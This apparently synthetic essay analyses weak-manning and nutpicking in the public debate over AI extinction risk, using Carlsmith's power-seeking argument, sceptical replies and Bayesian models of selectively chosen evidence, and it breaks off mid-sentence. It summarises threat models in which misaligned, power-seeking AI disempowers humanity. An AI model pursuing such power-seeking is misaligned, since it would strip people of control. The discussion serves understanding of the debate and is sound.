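# Weak-manning and nutpicking in the AI risk debate

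## What weak-manning and nutpicking are, and who the sides in the AI risk debate are

Weak-manning and nutpicking are two ways of making the other side of a dispute look worse than it is by choosing which part of it to show. Both are common in the public argument over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Specialists had argued about this for years before it reached a mass audience in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the big AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

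Six days later the American radio host Kim Komando (2026), in *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan*, explained to a general readership why some engineers fear losing control of AI. The headline is an example of weak-manning. People do say that someone could simply switch a dangerous machine off, but this is one of the doubters' weaker arguments, and a reader who sees only the headline may take it for their whole case. The body of the article is fairer. Komando grants three stronger points there: nobody knows when superintelligent AI will arrive, if it ever does; nobody can calculate a 10% chance of something that has never happened; and a company reportedly preparing to sell shares has a financial reason to talk up the power of its product.

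SE Gyges's newsletter *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026) is an example of nutpicking. It treats one social circle as the real centre of a research field and everyone else in the field as, in effect, a smokescreen. Whether or not the allegations about that circle are true, extending them to everyone who works on AI safety is a separate claim, and the title depends on it. SE Gyges argues for that claim by tracing one writer's influence on the founders of leading AI companies. This is evidence of influence, but it shows little about how ordinary researchers in the field live or reason.

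Weak-manning a side means refuting its weakest real argument as if that settled the matter. Nutpicking means presenting its least careful member as typical. A reader can identify weak-manning by finding one better argument from the same side, but identifying nutpicking takes some kind of count of how many members resemble the one presented.

### Where the word "nutpicking" comes from

The word "nutpicking" came out of a contest in August 2006 on the blog that Kevin Drum, an American liberal, wrote for the Washington Monthly. A reader had complained about people who searched blogs' open comment threads for the wildest remarks and presented them as proof that liberals were crazy. In *Comment Trawling*, Drum asked for a name that would shame people out of doing this. His model was Godwin's Law, the adage about comparisons with Hitler in online arguments, which he believed had made such comparisons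 rarer. He also proposed a "Kevin's Law", which held that anyone who has to rely on random blog commenters to show that some bad behaviour is widespread has more or less shown that it isn't.

The next day, the Washington Monthly post *Nutpicking* announced the winning entry, from a commenter who signed as BlueMan. The man who had suggested the contest judged it. Years later, in Mother Jones, Drum identified him as Bill Wasik, by then an editor at the New York Times Magazine.

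Kevin's Law rests on a sensible inference. A critic looking for the other side's lunatics will presumably show the worst ones they find, so if those are a few anonymous strangers, the lunacy cannot be very common. This inference doesn't apply when the critic's example is famous. In general, what a reader may infer from a chosen example is a question of probability.

Drum wanted a word that people could use "as a handy slur", and had conservative offenders in mind. But Barry Popik's collection of early uses, *Nutpicking (nut + nitpicking/cherry-picking)*, includes a forum post from three days after the contest that describes the practice on the left as well as the right. By 2010 David Weigel was using the word in the Washington Post to defend the conservative tea party movement against cameramen who filmed the craziest sign at a rally. In Mother Jones, Drum also extended the word to reporters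 who search Twitter for inflammatory remarks without checking whether the person who made them has any following.

### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

Nutpicking is related to the older straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's argument that a critic attacks in place of the real one. In a 1724 logic textbook, Isaac Watts complained about writers who dress up an adversary's opinion as they please and then triumph over "images of straw". The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton found no textbook entry for the straw man as a named fallacy before 1956.

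For most of that history, committing a straw man meant distorting an opponent's argument. The philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin argued in *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006) that there is a second way to commit one. Brian Ribeiro summarizes their division in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008). In the representation form, a critic misrepresents how strong a particular argument is. In the selection form, the critic misrepresents how strong the opposition is as a whole by answering a relatively weak opponent. Ribeiro worried that philosophy teachers might do this in their ordinary teaching.

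The selection form soon became known as the "weak man". In *Getting Duped* (2008), Yvonne Raley and Talisse say the critic may pick out either the weakest arguments or the weakest proponents, so the term covers much of what Drum's readers were calling nutpicking. One of their examples is a 2005 editorial by the conservative activist David Horowitz about Ward Churchill, a professor with radical views. Horowitz went on to claim that Churchill's convictions represented those of a substantial part of the academic community. Churchill did hold those views, but if Raley and Talisse are right, Horowitz was wrong to present them as representative.

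Scott Aikin and John Casey (2014), in *Don't Feed The Trolls*, count three forms, adding the hollow man, which is a silly position that the critic makes up and attributes to vague opponents. The usual sign is a phrase such as "some say", which avoids naming anybody. A real case can fit more than one form. In 2005 President George W. Bush answered critics of the Iraq war by saying that "some people" wanted the troops out "right now". Raley and Talisse class this as a straw man, because most opponents wanted a withdrawal over several months, but it would fit the hollow man just as well, because Bush did not name the "some people".

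The table compares the terms. Its examples are invented, and all are directed at people who argue that a capable AI system might resist being shut down.

| Term | What the critic puts on show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | A distorted version of a real argument | "They think the computer will wake up and hate us." |
| Weak man | A real but poor argument, treated as the best available | "One of them argued from a film plot. So much for the danger." |
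| Hollow man | A position that nobody in particular holds | "Some say we should smash every computer." |
| Nutpicking | A real but unusual person, treated as typical | "This man moved into a bunker. These are the people who worry about AI." |

A weak man is distinctive because it can be factually accurate. Aikin and Casey note that the depiction may be "even scrupulously accurate", and they illustrate this with an argument about local food. Serenity gives three reasons for buying it: local farming does without petroleum-intensive fertiliser, the food does not travel across the country, and the money supports nearby farms. Archer replies that the fuel saved on transport is trivial and calls the whole movement ludicrous. If Archer is right about the fuel, he has reported one of Serenity's reasons correctly and refuted it, but he has not answered the other two. His reply misleads by implication,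 because listeners ordinarily assume that a person who answers only one argument has picked the most important one.

Raley and Talisse think this makes weak men harder to spot than straw men. A distorted argument usually stays close enough to the original for an alert listener to guess what the original was. A weak man may look nothing like the stronger arguments the critic left out, so the listener has to know the subject already to notice the omission. This is a serious problem in the AI risk debate because the topic is new to most people.

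In the 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Weak Men Are Superweapons*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the term a narrower and better-known definition. He describes a straw man as a terrible argument that nobody really holds, and a weak man as one that "only a few unrepresentative people hold". His example is an atheist who argues against religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, a small group that pickets funerals. He adds that the atheist need not claim the group is typical, because talking about it often enough changes which believers come to mind when someone mentions religion.

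Unlike Aikin and Casey's definition, Alexander's requires that few people hold the argument. Most buyers of local food may well believe the point about fuel. "Just unplug it" could likewise be both popular and weak, which would make it a weak man for Aikin and Casey but not for Alexander. Aikin and Casey's wider definition is more useful here because it separates the quality of an argument from the number of people who hold it.

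Attacking a weak argument can be fair. Aikin and Casey object when the attack serves to end a discussion early and make the opponent look incompetent. They also describe the reverse, the "iron man", which is making an opponent's argument stronger than it is, and which they consider wrong in some cases. The more familiar term "steel man" means the strongest version of an opposing argument that one can build, and it is usually praise.

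### The worried and the sceptics

The AI risk debate has more than two sides. Katie McQue's guide for the American broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) sorted participants by whether they were motivated by far-future dangers, the damage that chatbots and fake videos were already doing, business revenue, or national security. Two rough labels are still useful, provided nobody mistakes them for organized parties.

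The worried are people who think AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Companies are trying to build systems more capable than any person, and the worried think nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably want what people want. Researchers call this problem alignment. In 2025, NPR asked how the companies would keep something smarter than us on our side if they built it. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Komando compares it to the enchanted broom in the Disney film *Fantasia*, which floods the workshop because it keeps doing what it was told.

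Estimates within this camp range from moderate to near-certain. People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at about 10–25%, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this was not unreasonable. The two figures now linked to Hinton don't necessarily conflict, because Hubinger's covers only ten years and Hinton was commenting on it rather than giving his own. But an opponent could still quote the 50% to portray Hinton as an alarmist, or both figures to portray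 him as muddled.

People worried about AI risk also disagree about what to do. Coxon resigned, while the company heads kept building AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Apparently even people close to the field were unsure which of its views are consensus, contested or fringe, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews with 17 specialists to find out.

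The sceptics are people who think the risk is very small, far off or badly argued for. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the estimate of Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, as 0%. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk by type, records the objection that doom scenarios rely on unknown mechanisms, or credit machines with intentions they cannot have, so that putting a probability on them is invalid. Other sceptics hold that if the danger is centuries away, people nearer to it will be better placed to act. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what kind of thing AI is. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)*, Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they cannot.

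A second group puts present harms first. Its members say that theatrical attention to extinction distracts from the damage AI is already doing, or that climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases are more credible threats. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story on the public, and that the real reply should address this framing rather than anyone's probability estimates. A person can hold that view without claiming to know that extinction is impossible.

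Others, often called accelerationists, want faster development. They believe AI will save lives, and conclude that we owe it to future generations to speed up the research. The investor Marc Andreessen argued for speed in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". The British magazine Prospect reported that in it he condemned the fear of fast AI development, along with "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "social responsibility". Sceptics in the second group care most about similar things, and some of them are probably closer to the worried than to Andreessen on regulation.

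The same person can be placed on both sides. Komando counts Elon Musk among the doubters of September 2026 because he called the alarm a "setup", but *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Musk, the head of xAI, with a p(doom) of 10–25%.

This variety gives opponents a choice of targets. A critic of people worried about AI risk can respond to Hubinger's 10% or Yudkowsky's near-certainty. A critic of the sceptics can respond to Ball's point about framing or quote the line in Andreessen's manifesto that accuses cautious people of wishing for "more suffering and death". Any of these choices would be accurate, but each would give the audience a different idea of who is on the other side.

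### Two filters between a side and its audience

Two choices affect what an outsider hears about the views of a side's members. The first is the side's own choice of which arguments and evidence to publish. According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, many ideas about AI safety exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. People usually choose what to publish in order to persuade, so the published case will tend to be better than the average private one.

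The second filter is the opponent's choice of which of those arguments and speakers to show an audience. Unlike the first, it tends to favor whatever is easiest to answer. Ball's essay begins with Coxon, a 27-year-old whom Ball calls a junior researcher, then goes on to Hinton, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Soares and Yudkowsky. If Ball had discussed only Coxon, the essay would have contained nothing false, but one anxious former employee would have represented everyone worried about AI, and a newcomer could not have told from the essay that anyone was missing.

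The first filter is also weaker than the word "filter" suggests, because anyone who agrees with a side in a public debate can post in its name. A careless post is as easy to quote as a careful book. Drum's nutpickers took their quotes from open comment threads, where nobody on the other side had chosen the speakers.

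## When attacking a weak argument misleads and when it is fair

Critics have to answer bad arguments, particularly popular ones. In *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey say that singling out an opponent's weakest argument is a fallacy only when the critic does it to end the discussion too early and to suggest, without good reason, that the opponent isn't competent to take part. Archer did both when he dismissed the whole local-food movement over one point about fuel.

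They contrast this with a conversation about gay marriage. Brad says he has heard many arguments against it. Angelina brings up a particularly bad one, from a blogger who wrote that if gay people could marry, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She picks the weakest argument available, but Brad already knows there are others, and she draws no conclusion about them. If she had added that this was the best argument opponents of gay marriage had, she would have weak-manned them.

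### Weak arguments that many people believe

Aikin and Casey add that a weak argument can have many adherents and crowd out better discussion, so refuting it is useful. A contributor to *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 22, 2023* (2023), a thread on the forum The Motte, quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who argues that simple arguments spread most easily and that a three-sentence argument is unlikely to be very good. If he is right, the arguments about AI that most people know, on both sides, will usually be worse than the ones specialists use.

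The contributor goes further and concludes that when a careful minority keeps having to supply better arguments for a position that most supporters hold for bad reasons, outsiders should start to suspect the position itself and ignore complaints about weak-manning. Another participant replied that many political questions are only about whether something should go up or down, so plenty of people with terrible reasons will end up on the right side. The reply seems right for AI risk, where much of the public argument is about whether to be more or less worried.

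The harm a weak man does depends on what the audience already knows. The Non Sequitur's *The weak man*, a blog post about Raley and Talisse's article, argues that defeating a weak argument someone actually makes "isn't a crime" unless the critic claims to have defeated a stronger one. A commenter, apparently Talisse, answered that an audience unfamiliar with the best opposing arguments will see no need to wait for a reply. The same refutation could therefore mislead radio listeners but not a seminar of AI researchers.

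Students are also an audience of this kind, which is why Ribeiro asked *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* Drawing on Ribeiro, Aikin and Casey say teachers use easy targets because they are historically interesting, easier to teach, and readily available. They think this is usually fine. A course on AI risk that assigned one short polemic from each side would presumably be fine too, if the teacher said that longer and better cases exist.

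### What happens to the rest of the side

Alexander's post on Slate Star Codex is mainly about how weak-manning harms people who never held the bad argument. The first harm he describes is that it changes which members people think of when someone mentions the group. People think about categories through central examples. A sparrow seems a more typical bird than an ostrich, but it would seem very strange on a planet where all the other birds were ostriches and emus. Once the Westboro Baptist Church has become an audience's central example of religion, any other believer has to spend the first five minutes of a speech explaining that they don't picket funerals.

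Alexander also thinks that people who see a terrible argument defeated become more likely to doubt the idea behind it, even when they later hear much better arguments for it. He calls this inoculation. Experiments can test this psychological claim, but the post relies on it without presenting any.

If both effects are real, moderates have a reason to defend extremists. Alexander imagines a Jew in czarist Russia who hears a series of hostile remarks about a Jewish murderer, Jewish bankers and so on. Some of the remarks are true and none is about him, so he lets each one pass. When he later gets into a business dispute with a neighbour, everyone is ready to take the neighbour's side. He would have been better off objecting from the start, even on behalf of people he disliked. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% could reason the same way about colleagues who put it at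 99%, and keep quiet about their mistakes.

Alexander still thinks the victims of an unrepresentative fringe have a right to complain, even though the complaint will unfairly hurt the rest of the group. He describes an atheist whose windows the Westboro Baptists keep breaking with bricks. Other religious people ask the atheist to stop complaining because he is making them look bad. He answers that he isn't much interested in religion and just wants the bricks to stop. Alexander doesn't resolve this conflict, and perhaps nobody can do so completely. Separating complaints about conduct from conclusions about beliefs does help. Anyone mistreated by members of a Berkeley social circle is entitled to say so in public, but the mistreatment doesn't justify concluding that AI is safe.

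### Chains and independent supports

Whether a critic can stop after refuting the weakest part of a case depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose that a conclusion needs three premises, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it are true. The probability that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.41.

If a critic shows that the probability of the last premise should be lowered from 0.5 to 0.05, the total falls to 0.04, and the critic doesn't need to discuss the other two premises. An equal reduction also lowers the total most when it applies to the weakest premise. Subtracting 0.1 from the 0.5 lowers the total to 0.32, while subtracting 0.1 from one of the 0.9s lowers it only to 0.36.

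Now suppose instead that the conclusion has three independent supports, any one of which would be enough, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The conclusion fails only if all three fail, so its probability is

1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.69.

Refuting the weakest support leaves 0.65, whereas refuting the strongest would leave 0.37. A critic who refutes only the weakest and claims to have won the argument badly misleads the audience. Archer's reply about fuel failed because Serenity's reasons for buying local food didn't depend on one another.

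Many real cases are mixed. If all three supports assume that somebody will build superhuman AI, and a critic shows that the chance of this is only one in ten, the 0.69 drops to 0.07. A shared assumption is therefore worth attacking even when it isn't the weakest point of any single argument.

### Which structure the AI arguments have

The best-known careful argument for catastrophe is a chain. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), reasons from six premises about the period up to 2070:

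1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
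6. This would be an existential catastrophe.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith put the overall probability above 10%. If six steps have a combined probability of 10%, they average about 68% each, so a person can find every premise more likely than not and still think catastrophe probably won't happen.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives an example of fair criticism of a chain of premises. He lists all six premises of Carlsmith's argument, mentions several places where other critics have attacked it, and then concentrates on instrumental convergence, which supports both the third and the fourth premises. Instrumental convergence is the claim that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad points out that Carlsmith's argument needs the much stronger claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently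 disempowering humanity. He says that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes only that the leading arguments don't establish the stronger claim.

An attack on a fairly chosen target can still be poor. Part of Thorstad's evidence is that the chatbot GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A system that had only learned to give acceptable answers would also have refused.

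Even a complete refutation of Carlsmith's argument would leave other routes to catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone into five types. In four of them somebody intends the killing (a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself), and in the other nobody does. They note that humanity has to prevent all five to survive, which is true by definition and does not show how likely any of them is. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people have mistakenly dismissed the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible, when in his view the more basic problem is that AI will make dangerous technologies easier to create.

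A long list of arguments can also make a case look better supported than it is. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from the research project AI Impacts, includes the argument that highly competent AI agents with the wrong goals would win out over humans. Another of the ten is that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities and would lose that position to a superior "species". Both assume that greater ability brings control, so an objection to this assumption weakens both.

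Logan Zoellner makes this complaint in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. Zoellner thinks most of the weak arguments are rephrasings of a single one, and so counts them together as one bit of evidence, which doubles the odds. Zoellner says this would raise a starting estimate from 13% to 30%, though doubling the odds gives 23%. Ten independent arguments of one bit each would raise it from 13% to more than 99%. The final estimate therefore depends heavily on how much the arguments overlap, which nobody seems to have measured.

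Zoellner also distrusts long arguments because each extra step can be wrong. Commenters objected that many sentences in a long argument only explain what the author means and aren't needed for the conclusion. One added that what matters is the number of necessary premises, including unstated ones. So a short argument isn't automatically safer. For example, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that the "goal-directed" systems that companies have reason to build may not be goal-directed in the sense that would make them want to control the universe. An argument that uses the word in both senses leaves out the premise that the first kind of system is also the second kind.

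Sceptics also use arguments with a chain of steps. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one. According to this argument, AI could threaten humanity's existence only through human frailty, roughly the failings of the people involved. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and there are already other good reasons to reduce them. So there is little need to spend significant resources on AI takeover scenarios. The paper marks the last step as open to debate, and it looks like the weakest, because a measure that reduces a risk may not reduce it enough. A critic worried about AI risk could fairly attack only this step.

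An argument that is a chain for one side gives the other side independent supports, and vice versa. A sceptic needs only one good objection to break Carlsmith's chain, so different sceptics' objections are independent supports, and refuting the worst of them does little to defend the chain. But a sceptic who says that the total risk is close to zero has to rule out every route to catastrophe, which makes that claim a chain. In the example with three supports, the probability that all of them fail is only 0.31.

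### Answering a side with no agreed spokesman

A critic who wants to answer the strongest case has to identify it first. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites it. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and were replying to critics who had told them their work would destroy the world. They chose to respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they consider Yudkowsky the community's central figure and the book the closest thing to a canonical case.

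They object mainly that the book offers parables instead of evidence. They also attack its comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which hold none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every part of a neural network directly. They conclude that developers have much finer control over what an AI comes to want than evolution had over what humans want. They also doubt that engineers will get only "one try", since AI systems will presumably pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable.

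When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who was largely convinced by Yudkowsky and Soares said their book wasn't the best version of their argument. If there is no single best text, the commenter wrote, "you can engage with multiple texts", as academics normally do. The commenter also thought the essay had made too much of the book's claim that AIs will have alien preferences, because a superintelligence with ordinary selfish human preferences would be dangerous too. A defender of the essay answered that this was a new argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject, and that critics may reasonably take two authors' latest and most careful book as their considered view. But the defender conceded that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute the AI safety community as a whole.

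Others defended the book itself. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. summarized the book's argument chapter by chapter in a few phrases. S.K. called Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that hurts how readers receive the argument but doesn't affect whether it is true. On the forum, a commenter attacked the point about evolution, arguing that developers train a whole network through a fairly simple rule and that DNA could encode a rule like that.

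The choice of target seems defensible. The book is recent and famous, and Barnett and colleagues quote it at length and discuss its online appendix. If S.K.'s summary is accurate, the book's argument also depends on every one of its steps, including the claim that developers can't predict what an AI will want. But Barnett and colleagues draw a conclusion that goes beyond the book when they say that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing AI systems. The failure of one argument for near-certain extinction couldn't establish that, and they would still need to answer Carlsmith's six premises and his estimate of more than 10%.

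Sceptics don't have an agreed spokesman either, so in *Against Doom & Pause AI* Gyges assembles a canon of sceptical writing from several authors. Gyges tried to choose pieces that overlap little and that would each, if wrong, considerably strengthen the case for inevitable doom. This gives opponents a fair set of arguments to attack, but it is one sceptic's selection, and it is directed at the claim that doom is almost certain, which many worried people don't make.

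### Accepting a distorted version of one's own view

Philosophers have usually assumed that a straw man fools the audience but not its victim, who knows what she meant. Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, argues that it can fool the victim too. This can happen when she lacks the concept she needs to explain her point. Stevens imagines Susan, who quits her job in the early 1970s because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Her father replies that every workplace has annoying people. Susan has no better word for what happened, so she accepts his description, agrees that it was no reason to quit, and asks for her job back.

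People can also forget their own reasoning. In another of Stevens's examples, Finn once worked out a detailed answer to his partner's objections to private schools. A year later he remembers only the conclusion. When his partner tells him he was just rationalizing his snobbery, he believes it.

Stevens considers a straw man that fools its victim worse than an ordinary one, because the victim loses the original argument and can't correct the record. Even a sympathetic listener may cause this, by replacing the victim's reasons with ones that make more sense to the listener. Her examples involve distorted arguments, but weak-manning could plausibly have the same effect, especially on a side with no standard text. Someone who read a careful case about AI years ago, and has since heard opponents refute only the crudest version of it, may come to think the crude version was what convinced them.

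### Tests of fairness

A reader can check most refutations without being an expert:

- Look for a named person and a text. If the critic gives neither, there is no way to tell a weak man from a hollow man.
- Compare what the critic refuted with what the critic concludes. Thorstad's conclusion is about the leading arguments for one claim, and so was his paper.
- Ask what believers would do if the argument failed. If they would have to give up the conclusion, the critic needs nothing more. If they would just move on to another reason, the critic still has to answer that one.
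- See whether the critic mentions that other arguments exist. A remark as short as Brad's is enough.
- If the critic's excuse is that the bad argument is popular, ask how popular. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the contributor to The Motte also quotes, distinguishes foolish positions that no adherents hold from those that some, many or most of them hold. A critic who says "most" needs a count.
- Test the complaint as well. People who say that a critic has weak-manned them should be able to point to the better argument. When the essay's defender asked for the best version of the case for doom, the commenter mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some videos, but admitted to not being the right person to ask.

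## What a reader can infer from examples an opponent chose

The number of arguments a critic could choose from largely determines how much an accurately quoted weak argument misleads an audience. A small model shows how, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured the strength of arguments about AI numerically.

Suppose two sides have ten arguments each. Every argument has a strength between 0 (worthless) and 1 (as good as an argument gets). All values in that range are equally likely, and each argument's strength is independent of the others. Readers correctly judge every argument they see, but they don't see all of them.

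### Two equal sides that look unequal

Ten random points cut the line from 0 to 1 into eleven pieces with the same average length, 1/11. If the points represent the strengths of a side's ten arguments, the weakest has an expected strength of 1/11, or about 0.09, and the strongest 10/11, or about 0.91.

People who hear about the dispute only from side A see A's best argument and B's worst. On average these are 0.82 apart, which is most of the scale, even though the two sides are equal. People who hear only from side B see an equally large gap in B's favor. The two audiences reach opposite conclusions about who is winning, although both have judged real arguments correctly.

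A side first chooses which arguments to publish, and a critic then chooses examples from those. The first choice limits the effect of the second. If a side publishes only the best five of its ten arguments, the weakest one published is the sixth from the bottom, with an expected strength of 6/11, or 0.55. A critic choosing from those five can make the sides look only 0.36 apart.

This protection disappears when anyone can speak for the side. Suppose twenty supporters each post one argument of random strength alongside the five careful ones. The weakest argument available to a critic now averages about 1/21, or 0.05. With a thousand such posts, it averages 0.001. The side's best argument also improves, from 0.91 to 0.999, but by much less than the weakest one falls, from 0.55 to almost zero. For the same reason, a movement is easier to nutpick when nobody can turn away its least careful members.

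The AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2023), in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, passed on a related worry that Ronny Fernandez raised about AI risk. Fernandez thinks people judge a claim by the average quality of the arguments they have heard for it, rather than by the best argument. Turning a complicated thesis into a social movement would then lower the average quality of its arguments, and its opponents would start to look like the reasonable ones.

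If Fernandez is right, people can weak-man themselves. In the model, the average strength of a speaker's arguments is 0.86 if they give only their best two and 0.5 if they give all ten. Kokotajlo reported something like this from conversations about how soon advanced AI will arrive. When he listed his reasons from most to least important, listeners would seize on a dubious one near the end, and he suspected he would have done better to stop after two. One commenter didn't recognize the pattern and suggested that people respond to whatever they have the most to say about. Kokotajlo himself asked whether the claim was true, so it is best treated as a guess.

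### What one bad argument should do to a reader's opinion

Now suppose a side can be sound or unsound. A sound side's arguments range in strength from 0 to 1, as before, and an unsound side's range from 0 to 0.5, with all values in each range equally likely. A reader who doesn't know which kind of side they are dealing with sees one argument with a strength of 0.05.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the side is sound, divided by its probability if the side is unsound. The reader multiplies their previous odds that the side is sound by this ratio to get the new odds. The observation counts against the side if the ratio is below 1 and in its favour if the ratio is above 1.

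If the reader came across the argument at random, the ratio is 1/2, because an unsound side's arguments all fall within half the range and so are twice as dense there as a sound side's. A reader who started at even odds should now give the side a 33% chance of being sound.

If a critic searched all ten arguments and picked the worst, the other nine must all be stronger than 0.05. On a sound side, each of them has a 0.95 chance of that. On an unsound side the chance is 0.9, because a tenth of its narrower range lies below 0.05. Any of the ten could have been the weakest, which adds a factor of 10 to both lines:

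Sound side: 10 × 1 × 0.95⁹ = 6.30

Unsound side: 10 × 2 × 0.9⁹ = 7.75

Likelihood ratio: 6.30 / 7.75 = 0.81

(These are probability densities, so they can exceed 1.) Starting from even odds, the reader should now give the side a 45% chance of being sound. The argument is as bad as before, but it is much weaker evidence against the side, because even a sound side with ten arguments will usually have a poor one.

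Suppose instead that the worst argument the critic could find has a strength of 0.3. This is still a weak argument, and a random one of that strength would again give a ratio of 0.5. But it would be remarkable for an unsound side to have nine others that were all better:

Sound side: 10 × 1 × 0.7⁹ = 0.404

Unsound side: 10 × 2 × 0.4⁹ = 0.00524

Likelihood ratio: 0.404 / 0.00524 = 77

A reader who started at even odds would now put the chance that the side is sound at 99%, because the examples the critic chose to damage it are strong evidence in its favor.

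A worst-of-ten argument stops counting against a side and starts counting for it at 0.069, which is very low. Even a completely worthless one can only halve the odds. So a reader who knows that a hostile critic searched thoroughly should rarely change their mind much because of the bad argument the critic found, and should sometimes move toward the side being criticized.

### The rule behind the choice

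The same facts can support opposite conclusions, depending on how a speaker chose them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever happened, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1 in favour of heads. If the speaker instead reports every head and no tails, the report is still true, but the other seven flips must have been tails, so the odds are 8/128, or 1 to 16.

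Yudkowsky makes the same point about the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host then opens another to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens an empty room, the contestant should switch to the remaining door. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the money, switching always loses. A hostile critic resembles the second host, and readers who forget this will treat a chosen example as if they had found it by chance.

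People do sometimes reason about a speaker's motives in this way. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) ran a game called the Stick Contest. (This is Samuel Barnett of Princeton, not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) A participant acting as judge had to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, was above or below five inches. A contestant who could see all five sticks, and who was openly rewarded for one of the two verdicts, showed the judge one of them.

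Suppose a contestant who wants the verdict "longer" shows one of five sticks, and it is six inches long. Taken at face value, it is mild evidence for "longer". But if it is the longest of the five, the other four are between one and six inches and will average about 3.5. All five will then average about 4 inches, so the right verdict is probably "shorter".

Of the 723 participants, 67% had said beforehand that they expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, their belief moved against the contestant, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other 33% didn't expect the strongest stick, and stayed at 50.1. A hostile search for a side's worst argument works the same way, except that the searcher shows the weakest example instead of the strongest. The experiment used sticks so that nobody would have prior opinions about the evidence,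 and people are probably less careful when they care about the subject. Even with sticks, a third of the participants started from an assumption that would make them take an opponent's example at face value.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *But have they engaged with the arguments*, Raemon describes having held off from fully accepting the arguments for AI risk, because they were complicated and a clever person might have made them convincing even if they were false. One thing that changed Raemon's mind over four years was reading the critics' replies, including some from the economist Robin Hanson, which didn't seem to show an understanding of the arguments. This is good reasoning if the replies were the best the sceptics had. If they were just the ones that people in Raemon's circle liked to discuss, they had already passed through the second filter.

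Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to dismiss anything unwelcome. Someone who knows a subject well enough to take sides has probably heard their own side's best arguments, so they have no reason to assume that an opponent's good point has an answer they haven't seen, and the point still counts. The people who should discount heavily are those hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side only.

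### Finding a crank among 10,000 people

The same reasoning applies to nutpicking, which uses people instead of arguments. Suppose 10,000 people speak publicly for a side, and a critic looks for cranks among them. The critic has ten to choose from if 0.1% of the speakers are cranks, and a thousand if 10% are. A thorough search will find at least one in either case, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1, and the audience learns almost nothing from it about how common cranks are.

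A random sample is different. The chance of finding at least one crank among 20 people picked at random is

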